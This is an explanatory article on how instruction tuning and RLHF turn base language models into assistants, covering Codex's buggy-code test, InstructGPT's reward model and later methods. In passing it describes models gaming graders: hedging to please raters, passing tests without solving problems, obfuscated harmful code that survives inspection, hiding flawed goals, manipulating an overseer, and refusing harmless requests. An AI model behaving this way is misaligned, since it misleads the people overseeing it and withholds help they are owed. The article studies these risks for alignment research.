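# Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as ways to make language models cooperative helpers

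## Why a model that imitates people is not yet a helper

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) train a language model, a program that continues text, to carry out requests. In instruction tuning, developers collect written instructions with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. In RLHF, people compare the model's own outputs, and developers train a predictor of those people's preferences, then train the model to score well on it. Both methods came into wide use between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made their results familiar to the public.

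A model trained only to imitate human writing tends to answer as a certain kind of writer would, mistakes included, even when it could produce a better answer. Researchers adopted instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback partly because of this fault. It matters most to researchers who hoped to build larger question-answering systems from many copies of such models.

### Base models and prompts

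GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, is the standard example of a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Software cuts the training text, much of it from the web, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training minimizes the sum, over all positions $t$, of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum has no term for truth or usefulness to a reader. If people often write a certain false sentence in a certain context, a model does better by this measure when it gives that sentence a high probability there.

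To produce text, the software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. An ordinary user steers a base model mainly through the prompt, which is the text they supply at the start. Predicting the next word can be useful, although Karlsson, introducing GPT-3 to newcomers, conceded that it might not sound that way. The user has to write the opening of a document whose likely continuation contains what they want. For example, someone who wants a translation can type three French sentences, each followed by its English version, and then a fourth French sentence alone. But someone who types only a question may get a list of further questions, because such lists are common on the web.

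The choice of document also affects the quality of the answer. A base model is likely to answer a question about a rash with a forum reply if the question is phrased as a forum post, and with a handbook entry if it appears under a heading in a medical handbook. The user has to guess which imagined author would answer best. Karlsson recommended text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model with further training on what users intend, and observed that it let people be "a bit sloppier" with their prompts.

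### HCH and its nodes

Some years before GPT-3, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a scheme in which the imitation of people would be a virtue. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined tree of people who answer a question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who may do the same in turn. Each member of the tree is a node and answers one sub-question. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained the idea in a podcast interview with Filan (2021): a good answer is roughly what a person would say after more thought and with more resources, and the tree is a way of making that specific. Her example was a question about holidays. With one branch carried a step further, the tree looks like this:

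- Where should I go on holiday?
  - Which climates do I like, and which places have them?
  - What do flights to those places cost?
  - Do I need a passport to go there, and is mine ready?
    - How long would a renewal take?

Each copy passes its answer up the tree. The copy at the bottom looks up passport renewal times and reports, say, six weeks. The copy above it finds that the passport has expired and reports that trips abroad must wait until the new one arrives. The person at the top considers this along with the reports on climate and fares, and chooses. Each node does only a small part of the work, and the hope is that a large enough tree could answer questions far beyond the ability of any one member.

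Nobody can copy people, so the scheme uses models that imitate them. In Barnes's description, developers first train a model to imitate a person on small tasks. The person then tackles larger tasks by handing parts of them to that model, and developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. The second model does the work of a tree two levels deep, and further rounds add depth. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M) as what a human answers when they can consult the model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). In the limit the two agree, and that fixed point is HCH. Reaching the limit would require a perfect predictor, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so a real system could only approximate it.

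GPT-3 made the first step look easy, because the nodes exchange questions and answers in writing, which is what GPT-3 imitates. It had also absorbed a great deal of general knowledge. Barnes, speaking of debate, a related scheme in which two models argue before a human judge, said that developers who started from a model like GPT-3 would only need a training signal that gets it "to tell you what it knows". Hubinger thought that imitating human language would probably be competitive with other methods at highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, though not at fine motor control. He also saw a safety advantage: if HCH consists entirely of humans, and developers can control what those humans do, then all of its power to search for good answers comes from people. An early informal post, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, tried the idea on a toy problem. A question-and-answer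 session produced a recursive procedure for splitting a list into smaller lists, and the next stage was to have GPT-3 carry out the components it had suggested. This is weak evidence, since much of the guidance came from the questions.

The scheme assumes that people can break hard problems into easier ones. Hubinger pointed out that it would fall short if some problems can be solved only by flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. It also assumes that the people in the tree mean to help, since Barnes's reason for trusting the tree's answers was that it is "all made of humans who are trying to give a good answer".

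A base model offers no such assurance. GPT-3 learned from careful experts and also from people who were guessing, joking or selling something, and the prompt influences whose writing it continues. It may answer the flights node of the holiday tree with the sort of figure that people quote from memory on a travel forum. The person one level up does not know the answer, so they cannot easily tell if the figure is wrong, and it goes into the final choice. In a large tree, the same fault could occur in thousands of places.

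### Insincere imitation and inability

Insincere imitation is output that matches what the imitated author would write even though the model could produce something truer or more helpful. The word "insincere" implies no hidden motive. Insincere imitation differs from inability, where the model has no better answer to give. GPT-3 on its own could not give today's fares because its training text stopped before today, so a wrong fare from it reflects missing information. But if the model repeats a folk remedy when the prompt resembles a forum post and gives the correct treatment when the prompt resembles a textbook, the knowledge was available and the first prompt failed to bring it out. More data may fix missing information, but a model that gets better at imitating a mistaken author will reproduce the mistake more faithfully.

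A Princeton lecture credits the researcher Sam Bowman with an informal definition of the alignment problem: how to adapt AI systems that have useful skills so that they reliably use those skills for the things we want. Its example is a question for GPT-3 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. The question asks for great financial investments with no risk at all, which presupposes that such investments exist. A web page that opened with that question might well go on to list some.

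### A test with buggy code

OpenAI researchers made the distinction measurable in the summer of 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A separate production version powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The further training again consisted of predicting the next token, so Codex still imitated people, specifically programmers.

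They call a model misaligned with its user if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and the model can both output A and tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A system that cannot do the task is, in their words, "just incompetent".

Chen and colleagues gave two sufficient conditions for calling a model "capable" of a task. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task by better prompting, by training on far less data than the original training used, or by any other technique that draws on a latent ability without adding a new one. The second is that the model can do another task that requires doing this one.

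For the test, the researchers used HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems, each with a description of the function to write and automatic checks that it works. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with one subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character. Such code compiles and often runs without an error, but it gives a wrong answer. They then had Codex models of various sizes attempt 158 problems. Some prompts opened with three correct solutions to other problems, some with three buggy solutions, and some with no examples. In another variant, the researchers added a comment before the task instructing the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

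The models wrote working code less often after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Instructing them to write correct code helped a little, but the gap remained. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it could, which suggests that it also underperformed in everyday use.

Larger models fell further short of their own best performance, which is the most telling part of the result because one would expect a larger model to overcome an ordinary weakness. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the experiment in the Alignment Newsletter, suggested that larger models are presumably better at picking up the correlation between earlier bugs and later ones. Chen and colleagues inferred that the problem would probably persist, and even get worse, with more data, more parameters and longer training.

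A rival explanation is that buggy code is strange input that leaves the model unable to write good code. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and the bugs they chose were common ones. Their other claim, that Codex could tell when the user wanted correct code, is less well supported. It rests on the modest assumption that a little extra training would easily teach Codex to detect the instruction.

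The finding suggests a problem for a tree of models, where each node's prompt contains the answers of the nodes below it. One careless answer may mislead the node above and also mark the document as one in which careless answers are normal. Chen and colleagues did not test such trees, so this is an extrapolation, but the buggy examples in their prompts play much the same role as bad sub-answers would.

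### Two objections

The definition is hard to apply, and Chen and colleagues admitted in a footnote that it has "various problems and subtleties". A and B can stand for particular outputs or for properties of outputs. If A is one exact program, it is unclear what it would mean for the model to recognise when the user wants precisely that program. If A is the property of working correctly, the user probably also cares about other properties, such as brevity and clarity, and a model that trades some of one for more of another has not necessarily let the user down. Strictly, one would have to show that the model could have produced a better overall combination of properties and had a fair idea of how the user weighs them. The bug test still works, since a hidden error brings the user no compensating benefit.

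Capability is harder to establish. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs can show that a model does the second task, but has to guess about its inner workings to claim that it can do the first. A model might also use information in some tasks but not give it in a direct answer, whatever the prompt and even after a small amount of training. The definition is therefore better for identifying particular cases of misalignment than for showing that a model has none.

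The other objection is that Codex did what its developers had trained it to do. In the discussion below Shah's summary, a commenter argued that buggy code is most likely to be followed by more buggy code, and that anyone who understood the training would have predicted this. On this view, a base model resembles a simulator of the processes that produce text, and people get good results from it by learning to treat it as a system that continues prompts. Shah answered that he cared whether the model solved his problem, whatever it had been trained to do, and that an obvious fault is still a fault. Researchers readily call a game-playing program misaligned when it scores points by an unintended trick, even though that program is also doing what its training rewarded.

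The two largely agreed on the facts, and both accepted that a base model does not work out what the user means and then do it. The commenter even saw this as an advantage, since a user can redirect a model that has no goals of its own by changing the prompt. But Shah's standard is the one that matters to anyone who wants to use the model as a node, because explaining why a bad answer was probable does not repair the tree.

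### Ability that stays unused

Ajeya Cotra described the same gap a few months before the Codex paper, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which she wrote in a personal capacity while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and it seemed to her "smart enough" to give better medical advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. Instead, it played "a strange improv game" with the prompt, in the role of a random internet user. She proposed that researchers practise closing the gap between what the model was capable of and what they could get it to provide.

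She calls a model narrowly superhuman if it has the potential to outdo some sizeable group of people at a particular task. She was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing research, for which nobody can write down an adequate scoring rule. Go is not one of them, even though the program AlphaGo Zero plays it better than any human, because wins and losses provide an exact signal that brings out the program's full strength. With health advice, the people judging the answers may understand less than the model does, so they need a way to get its best answer and a way to tell whether they have it.

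Cotra suggested an exercise called "sandwiching" as a check. Researchers choose a model that is more able than one group of people but less able than another. They train it with demonstrations and feedback from the more able group, then try to reach the same performance using only the less able group. That group may use other models as aids, or split the problem among many people as in HCH. For example, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model to the level that software engineers had reached with it. The exercise works only if researchers keep the experts' knowledge out of the second round of training. Cotra doubted that human demonstrations alone would be enough for such tasks and expected that RLHF would probably be necessary.

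Her framing assumes that the model already has the knowledge and that training can draw it out. But GPT-3's apparent grasp of medicine might have been so mixed up with everything else it had read that nothing in the model separated good advice from nonsense. In that case, training could succeed only by adding a filter for truth that the model lacked, and GPT-3 would have failed because it was unable to help after all. The truth presumably lay somewhere between these extremes, and the health example does not show where.

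People who cannot judge an answer reliably will reward answers that look good, so RLHF, which depends on their rewards, may train a model to produce answers that look good whether or not they are. Chen and colleagues listed RLHF among the promising remedies for Codex, along with cleaner training data and labels for code quality. But they also warned that a highly capable, misaligned model trained on user approval might write obfuscated code that passes careful inspection and still does something harmful.

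### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Developers did not wait for agreement on these points. The main steps came within two and a half years:

- **May 2020:** OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The essayist Gwern and others ask how far still larger models might go.
- **September 2020:** OpenAI researchers use human feedback to train a model that summarises Reddit posts. Its summaries surpass those that the posters themselves had written.
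- **March 2021:** Cotra proposes practice on narrowly superhuman models.
- **July 2021:** The Codex paper appears, with its test of buggy prompts.
- **September and October 2021:** Google's FLAN and then T0, the work of a large research collaboration, show what instruction tuning on many tasks can do.
- **Early 2022:** OpenAI presents InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained first on example answers and then with RLHF.
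- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

A user of ChatGPT could ask a plain question and get a reply without first working out which kind of document to imitate. Training may have stopped the model from imitating insincerely, so that it now gives the best answer it has, or it may have replaced that fault with another by teaching the model to give the answer its graders would like best. The model would be easier to use in either case.

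## How instruction tuning and RLHF work

The simplest way to spare users from choosing a document for the model to continue is to choose one for them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant and began with just a long prompt. Two of these researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which a person asks for help and the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The software placed this text before whatever the user typed, so the base model continued a document about a good assistant.

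A prompt does not change the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and nobody grades the model's output. The model still imitates an author, but that author is now a fictional assistant instead of an anonymous forum user. None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, presumably because they filled in the rest of the character from their training text. The prompt made small models worse at writing code but made those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better at it.

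Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have firm limits, because a prompt may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training text. They worried, for example, that a model might imply it can book a flight, as a human travel agent truthfully could. The model would be imitating a more courteous author, but the claim would still be insincere.

### Moving the prompt into the model

The fourteen conversations also took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that these models could read at once. Training the model on the conversations would free that space, but it would teach the model something different from what the prompt does. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. A model trained on that list learns that such lists are common, which gives it no reason to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

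Askell and colleagues therefore used what they call context distillation, which minimizes

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is a passage from a large body of ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model's probabilities, and $p_\theta$ is those of the model being trained, whose parameters are $\theta$. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they agree. The original model is given the prompt and then the passage, the new model is given only the passage, and training moves the new model's predictions towards the original's.

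The new model therefore imitates a model that is imitating a character. Crowd workers preferred the version with the full prompt over the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little.

### Instruction tuning with existing datasets

Instruction tuning replaces the invented conversations with many real answers. Language researchers had spent years building datasets for single tasks such as translation, in which each item pairs an input with a correct output. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote the items in 62 of these datasets as instructions with answers and used them to train a model called FLAN.

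One translation item pairs "The dog runs." with "Le chien court." A template turns the first sentence into "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and keeps the second as the target. The researchers wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset, and up to three could reverse the task. For example, a reversed template for a dataset of film reviews marked as positive or negative asks the model to write a review. When a task had only a few possible answers, the researchers listed them in the instruction, because the model might otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying yes.

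They then trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture, picking a template at random for each item and using at most 30,000 items from each dataset. Training took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's specialised processors.

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as the base model's training, but applies it to answers that somebody has selected as correct. The model therefore still learns by imitation, but from better examples. Because training treats every answer in the dataset as correct, the model is also trained to reproduce any mistakes those answers contain.

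To test whether the model could follow instructions for tasks it had not trained on, Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task and kept a whole group out of training whenever they tested on it. They also trained two variants without full instructions to check whether the instructions mattered. One saw only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation, and the other also saw the names of the task and dataset before each input. Both did substantially worse on unfamiliar tasks than the model trained on full instructions.

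A large research collaboration built T0 at about the same time (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*). They invited other researchers to write templates, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand the resulting prompt. One template for a logical inference dataset produces questions such as "If 'The museum closes at five' is true, is it also true that 'The museum is open at six'?" The target is "yes", "no" or "maybe", and in this case it is "no". T0 has 11 billion parameters and learned to produce the targets but not the questions.

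The collaboration took no position on why such training carries over to new tasks, because other researchers had questioned whether models depend on the meaning of a prompt at all. FLAN's weaker variants suggest that the wording matters, but they do not establish that a model interprets an instruction as a person would.

Both projects used tasks that are easy to score, but OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with other kinds of tasks. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers, whom OpenAI paid to write and rank answers, sort customers' requests by type. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of the requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming accounted for about 57%. No existing dataset holds a correct answer to an open-ended request, such as one for a story about a bear at the beach.

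### Demonstrations for InstructGPT

InstructGPT was OpenAI's attempt to train GPT-3 on requests like these. It has three stages.

| Stage | Training prompts | What labelers supply | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt | Imitation of the answers |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt | Imitation of the labelers' judgments |
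| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing new | Grades from the reward model, plus two terms that favour imitation |

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 labelers through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They screened candidates by how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and by how well they answered delicate requests. Most of the labelers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and used a shared chat room to settle doubtful cases, so the labels reflect OpenAI's preferences as well as the labelers' own.

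At first OpenAI had too few suitable prompts, because people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which did not reliably follow them. Labelers therefore wrote some. OpenAI trained a first model on labelers' answers and offered it to customers in early 2021. Most of the later data came from prompts that customers typed into an experimental web page for this model and its successors. A notice told customers that OpenAI might use their prompts for training. Labelers still wrote 11,295 of the prompts for the first stage, though many of these repeat one instruction with different examples attached. Half of the labelers' answers to labeler-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter.

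The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, works as in FLAN. The model sees a prompt and learns to reproduce the labeler's answer. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the answers sixteen times. After the first pass it got worse at predicting held-out answers, but labelers liked its output better after more passes, so skill at predicting labelers' answers was not a reliable measure of how much they would like the output. The researchers chose the final supervised model by its reward model score, which means that grading influenced even this stage, nominally one of pure imitation.

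### From rankings to a reward model

In the second stage, labelers judge answers that the model has written. They rate each on a scale from 1 to 7, note faults such as invented facts, and then rank all the answers to the prompt. Ranking has an advantage over demonstration when quality comes in degrees, because a model that learns by imitation has to train either on only the few best examples or on many mediocre ones as well. Askell and colleagues had found that training on ranked preferences greatly improved on imitation in such cases. They also found that for pass-or-fail questions, such as whether code works, training a model to tell right answers from wrong ones gave little or no benefit over imitation.

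The reward model is a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters whose last layer gives a single number, the score, instead of probabilities for the next token. Training minimizes

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$: the parameters of the reward model.
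- $x$: a prompt.
- $y_w$ and $y_l$: two answers to it, of which the labeler preferred $y_w$.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$: the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$: a function that turns any gap between scores into a probability.
- $D$: the collection of comparisons, with $E$ the average over it.
- $K$: the number of answers that the labeler ranked for the prompt.
- $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$: the number of pairs among them, from 6 when $K=4$ to 36 when $K=9$.

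Suppose a user asks the price of a flight to Lisbon next Friday, and the model, which cannot look up fares, writes four answers. In A, it says that it cannot look up fares, gives a typical range and suggests where to check. In B, it gives one exact fare from memory. In C, it says only that it does not know, and in D, it lists further questions about Lisbon. The labeler ranks the answers A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The reward model currently scores them 1.2, 0.4, 0.7 and −0.5, so it places C above B, although the labeler preferred B.

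| Labeler's preference | Gap between scores | Probability the reward model gives it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| A over D | 1.7 | 85% | 0.17 |
| B over C | −0.3 | 43% | 0.85 |
| B over D | 0.9 | 71% | 0.34 |
| C over D | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |

The average loss is 0.41. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The pair B and C contributes the most to the loss, so training mainly raises B's score and lowers C's. If the scores become 1.3, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, they match the ranking and the loss falls to 0.33.

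When labelers disagree, the gap between scores stays finite. If three labelers in four prefer one answer to another, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by $\log 3$, about 1.1. Comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs for each prompt at once.

Between C and B, the labeler preferred a confident figure to an admission of ignorance, and the reward model learned the same preference. Labelers could make this choice in good faith because their instructions for the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks, because these were what the researchers really cared about. They put helpfulness first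 in training because a model that prioritizes truthfulness and harmlessness must sometimes refuse a request, and they had not settled when it should. Such a model might also learn to refuse harmless requests.

InstructGPT's labelers were instructed to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why the model sometimes hedged on questions with a fairly clear answer. Training can thus make a model express doubt because graders like it, whether or not the model has any reason for doubt.

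Two labelers who compared the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Researchers in OpenAI's earlier summarization project had agreed with each other at the same rate. A single labeler judged most of the comparisons, so the data do not show which disagreements were careless errors and which were real differences in taste. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of labelers they had trained on and about 70% of the choices of those they had not. They had therefore learned preferences that labelers shared, at least among people hired and instructed by one company.

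### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. In the third stage, the model answers a customer's prompt and the reward model scores the answer, so no labeler has to read it. Another network, which starts as a copy of the reward model, estimates what reward to expect. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the choices that led to better-than-expected answers more likely, and limits how far any one update can change the probabilities. OpenAI repeated this for 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

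The full objective, which training maximizes, is

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\big]$$

$\pi_\phi^{RL}$ is the model in training, and $\phi$ is its parameters. $\pi^{SFT}$ is the supervised model it started from. Both give the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first average runs over customers' prompts and the current model's answers to them. The second runs over passages $x$ from GPT-3's original training text, $D_{pretrain}$. $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the third.

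The score $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the only measure of answer quality in this formula. Adding a constant to every score leaves the reward model's loss unchanged, so the researchers shifted the scores until the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. If the Lisbon scores are on that scale, answer A's 1.3 is above the average for human-written answers. Reinforcement learning can therefore push a model beyond its demonstrations, toward whatever answers the reward model scores highly.

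The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the supervised model. Suppose the model has become 22,000 times as likely as the supervised model to write answer A in full. The logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, so the penalty is 0.2 and the reward falls from 1.3 to 1.1. The penalty is small, but so is the change per token, since a 50-token answer reaches this ratio when each token becomes just 22% more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to make it harder for the model to drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. For a fixed reward model, an exact formula gives the best trade-off between score and penalty.

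The term with $\gamma$ rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. OpenAI included it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse on several public tests. Two of the three terms thus keep the model close to what it learned by imitation. The penalty keeps it close to the labelers' answers, and the $\gamma$ term keeps it close to the text that trained GPT-3. The remaining term rewards it for answers the grader approves of.

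Fine-tuning InstructGPT took far less computing than training GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of GPT-3's total, though this leaves out the labelers' time. Labelers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so other developers had good reason to copy the method.

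### Which models of 2022 used reinforcement learning

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for paying customers. Its announcement described both demonstrations and rankings, but a sidenote said that the models on sale used the same human data with a "similar but slightly different training method". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to this sidenote after many readers had concluded that the models on sale had gone through all three stages.

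OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers, which settled the matter:

- **text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001** had supervised training only. They learned to reproduce human demonstrations and also model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI called this method FeedME.
- **text-davinci-003**, which appeared in late November 2022, had reinforcement learning with PPO against a reward model.

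Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* used the same index and described the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in the same way. The earliest InstructGPT model, from 2021, had learned from demonstrations alone. So the cooperative behavior of text-davinci-002, which Karlsson recommended to beginners because it worked even with sloppy prompts, came from imitating selected answers.

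This matters for evidence from 2022 about text-davinci-002, which was trained without reinforcement learning. The LessWrong post corrects an earlier essay by the same author that blamed RLHF in its title for the model's oddities. Any study that treats the model as a product of reinforcement learning makes the same mistake. But graders still influenced the supervised models, because the model-written answers they imitated were those a labeler had given the top rating. In the discussion below the post, Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, said these answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits without going through it itself.

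### The recipe in 2026

By 2026 the three stages survive in outline, but human rankings are only one of several sources of grades. Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the ranked pairs themselves. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

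where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is its starting point. This is the reward model's loss with each score replaced by how much likelier the answer has become since training began. In its basic form, the model writes no new answers during training, which makes DPO simpler and cheaper than PPO. But the preferences are the same, and if labelers favoured answer B over answer C, DPO makes B more likely.

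Other methods replace human labelers with a model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, people write a short list of principles and a model applies them. The model first criticises and revises its own answers, and is trained to imitate the revisions. It then compares pairs of answers using a principle, and its choices replace human rankings as the training data for a reward model. The original version used the model's choices for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. An AI judge can grade far more answers than any team of labelers, but much of its judgment comes from training on human text and human ratings, so it may share their weaknesses.

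When a program can test the answer, training can use an automatic checker instead of a judge. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made this approach prominent in January 2025 with its model R1. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs the code against tests. Such a checker doesn't reward a confident tone, although a model may still find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Developers now commonly combine checkers for mathematics and code with preferences for most other tasks. No program can test whether holiday advice is good, for example, so the reward there still depends on the judgment of a person or another model.

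## Arguments about imitating people and seeking their approval

InstructGPT's objective rewards a model both for staying close to human writing and for earning a grader's approval. Years before OpenAI combined these aims, alignment researchers were already arguing about which was safer, mostly with far more capable systems in mind. Many of their arguments are informal, but the researchers disagree about which faults each kind of training should produce, so experiments can test their claims.

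### Copying the user

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He finds the idea more sensible than it first appears. Although the user is not in the machine's position, they can show it what to do there by operating it remotely. If the user is bad at the task, one AI can help them while another learns to imitate the pair, as in imitative amplification. A predictor can also use ordinary planning methods to work out which plan a person would choose.

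A model that imitates its user is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it will not plot to take over the world unless its user would.

Christiano's objection is that a machine with different abilities cannot copy a person exactly, and the closest copy may be useless. Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over on the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Let $q$ be the share of attempts on which the robot knocks them over. The chance that robot and person do the same thing on a given attempt is $0.05q$, which is largest when the robot always fails. The KL divergence gives the same verdict:

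$$D_{KL}(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{person}) = \begin{cases}\log 20 \approx 3.0 & \text{if } q = 1\\ \infty & \text{if } q < 1\end{cases}$$

This divergence is infinite for $q<1$ because the person never stacks slowly. Next-token training uses the divergence in the other direction, with the person first. There the robot is penalized for the missing quick stacks whatever it does, and the only term it can reduce is $-0.05\log q$, which is also smallest at $q=1$.

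The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never stacks them slowly. The robot could do this but copies the person's failure instead, which is insincere imitation. A language model makes the same mistake when it copies a travel agent's claim to have booked a flight.

The argument depends on models being less capable than people. It weakens as models match people at more tasks, and it would fail if imperfect imitators produced useful substitutes instead of whatever human behaviour is easy for them to imitate. Christiano's own response was to fall back on maximization, for example by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour.

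### Approval-directed agents

Christiano worked out a version of this in *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to actually rate an action, so he can oversee many such agents at once.

Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good his decisions can be. At chess, he plays the moves Hugh would think good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by imagining Hugh with hours to think, powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh could also rate small steps, such as which lines of play to examine next, and the combined result might be much smarter than Hugh himself.

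Christiano expected an approval-seeking agent to "fail gracefully". If the person rating its actions were apathetic and rated them superficially, the agent would behave half-heartedly, and somebody would soon notice. A machine with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error.

The ratings still need to reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh should instead give a very low rating to crossing a bridge that will collapse, and only a slightly low one to staying put when the bridge is safe.

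Christiano distinguished this agent from one that simply maximizes approval. A maximizer might find and take an action that Hugh would rate highly without understanding it. Christiano argued that if Hugh's approval also governed the steps of Arthur's reasoning, Arthur would not look for Hugh's mistakes. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, later made a related distinction. A plan to brainwash the overseer scores badly if the overseer rates it as he is now, but well if he rates it after being brainwashed.

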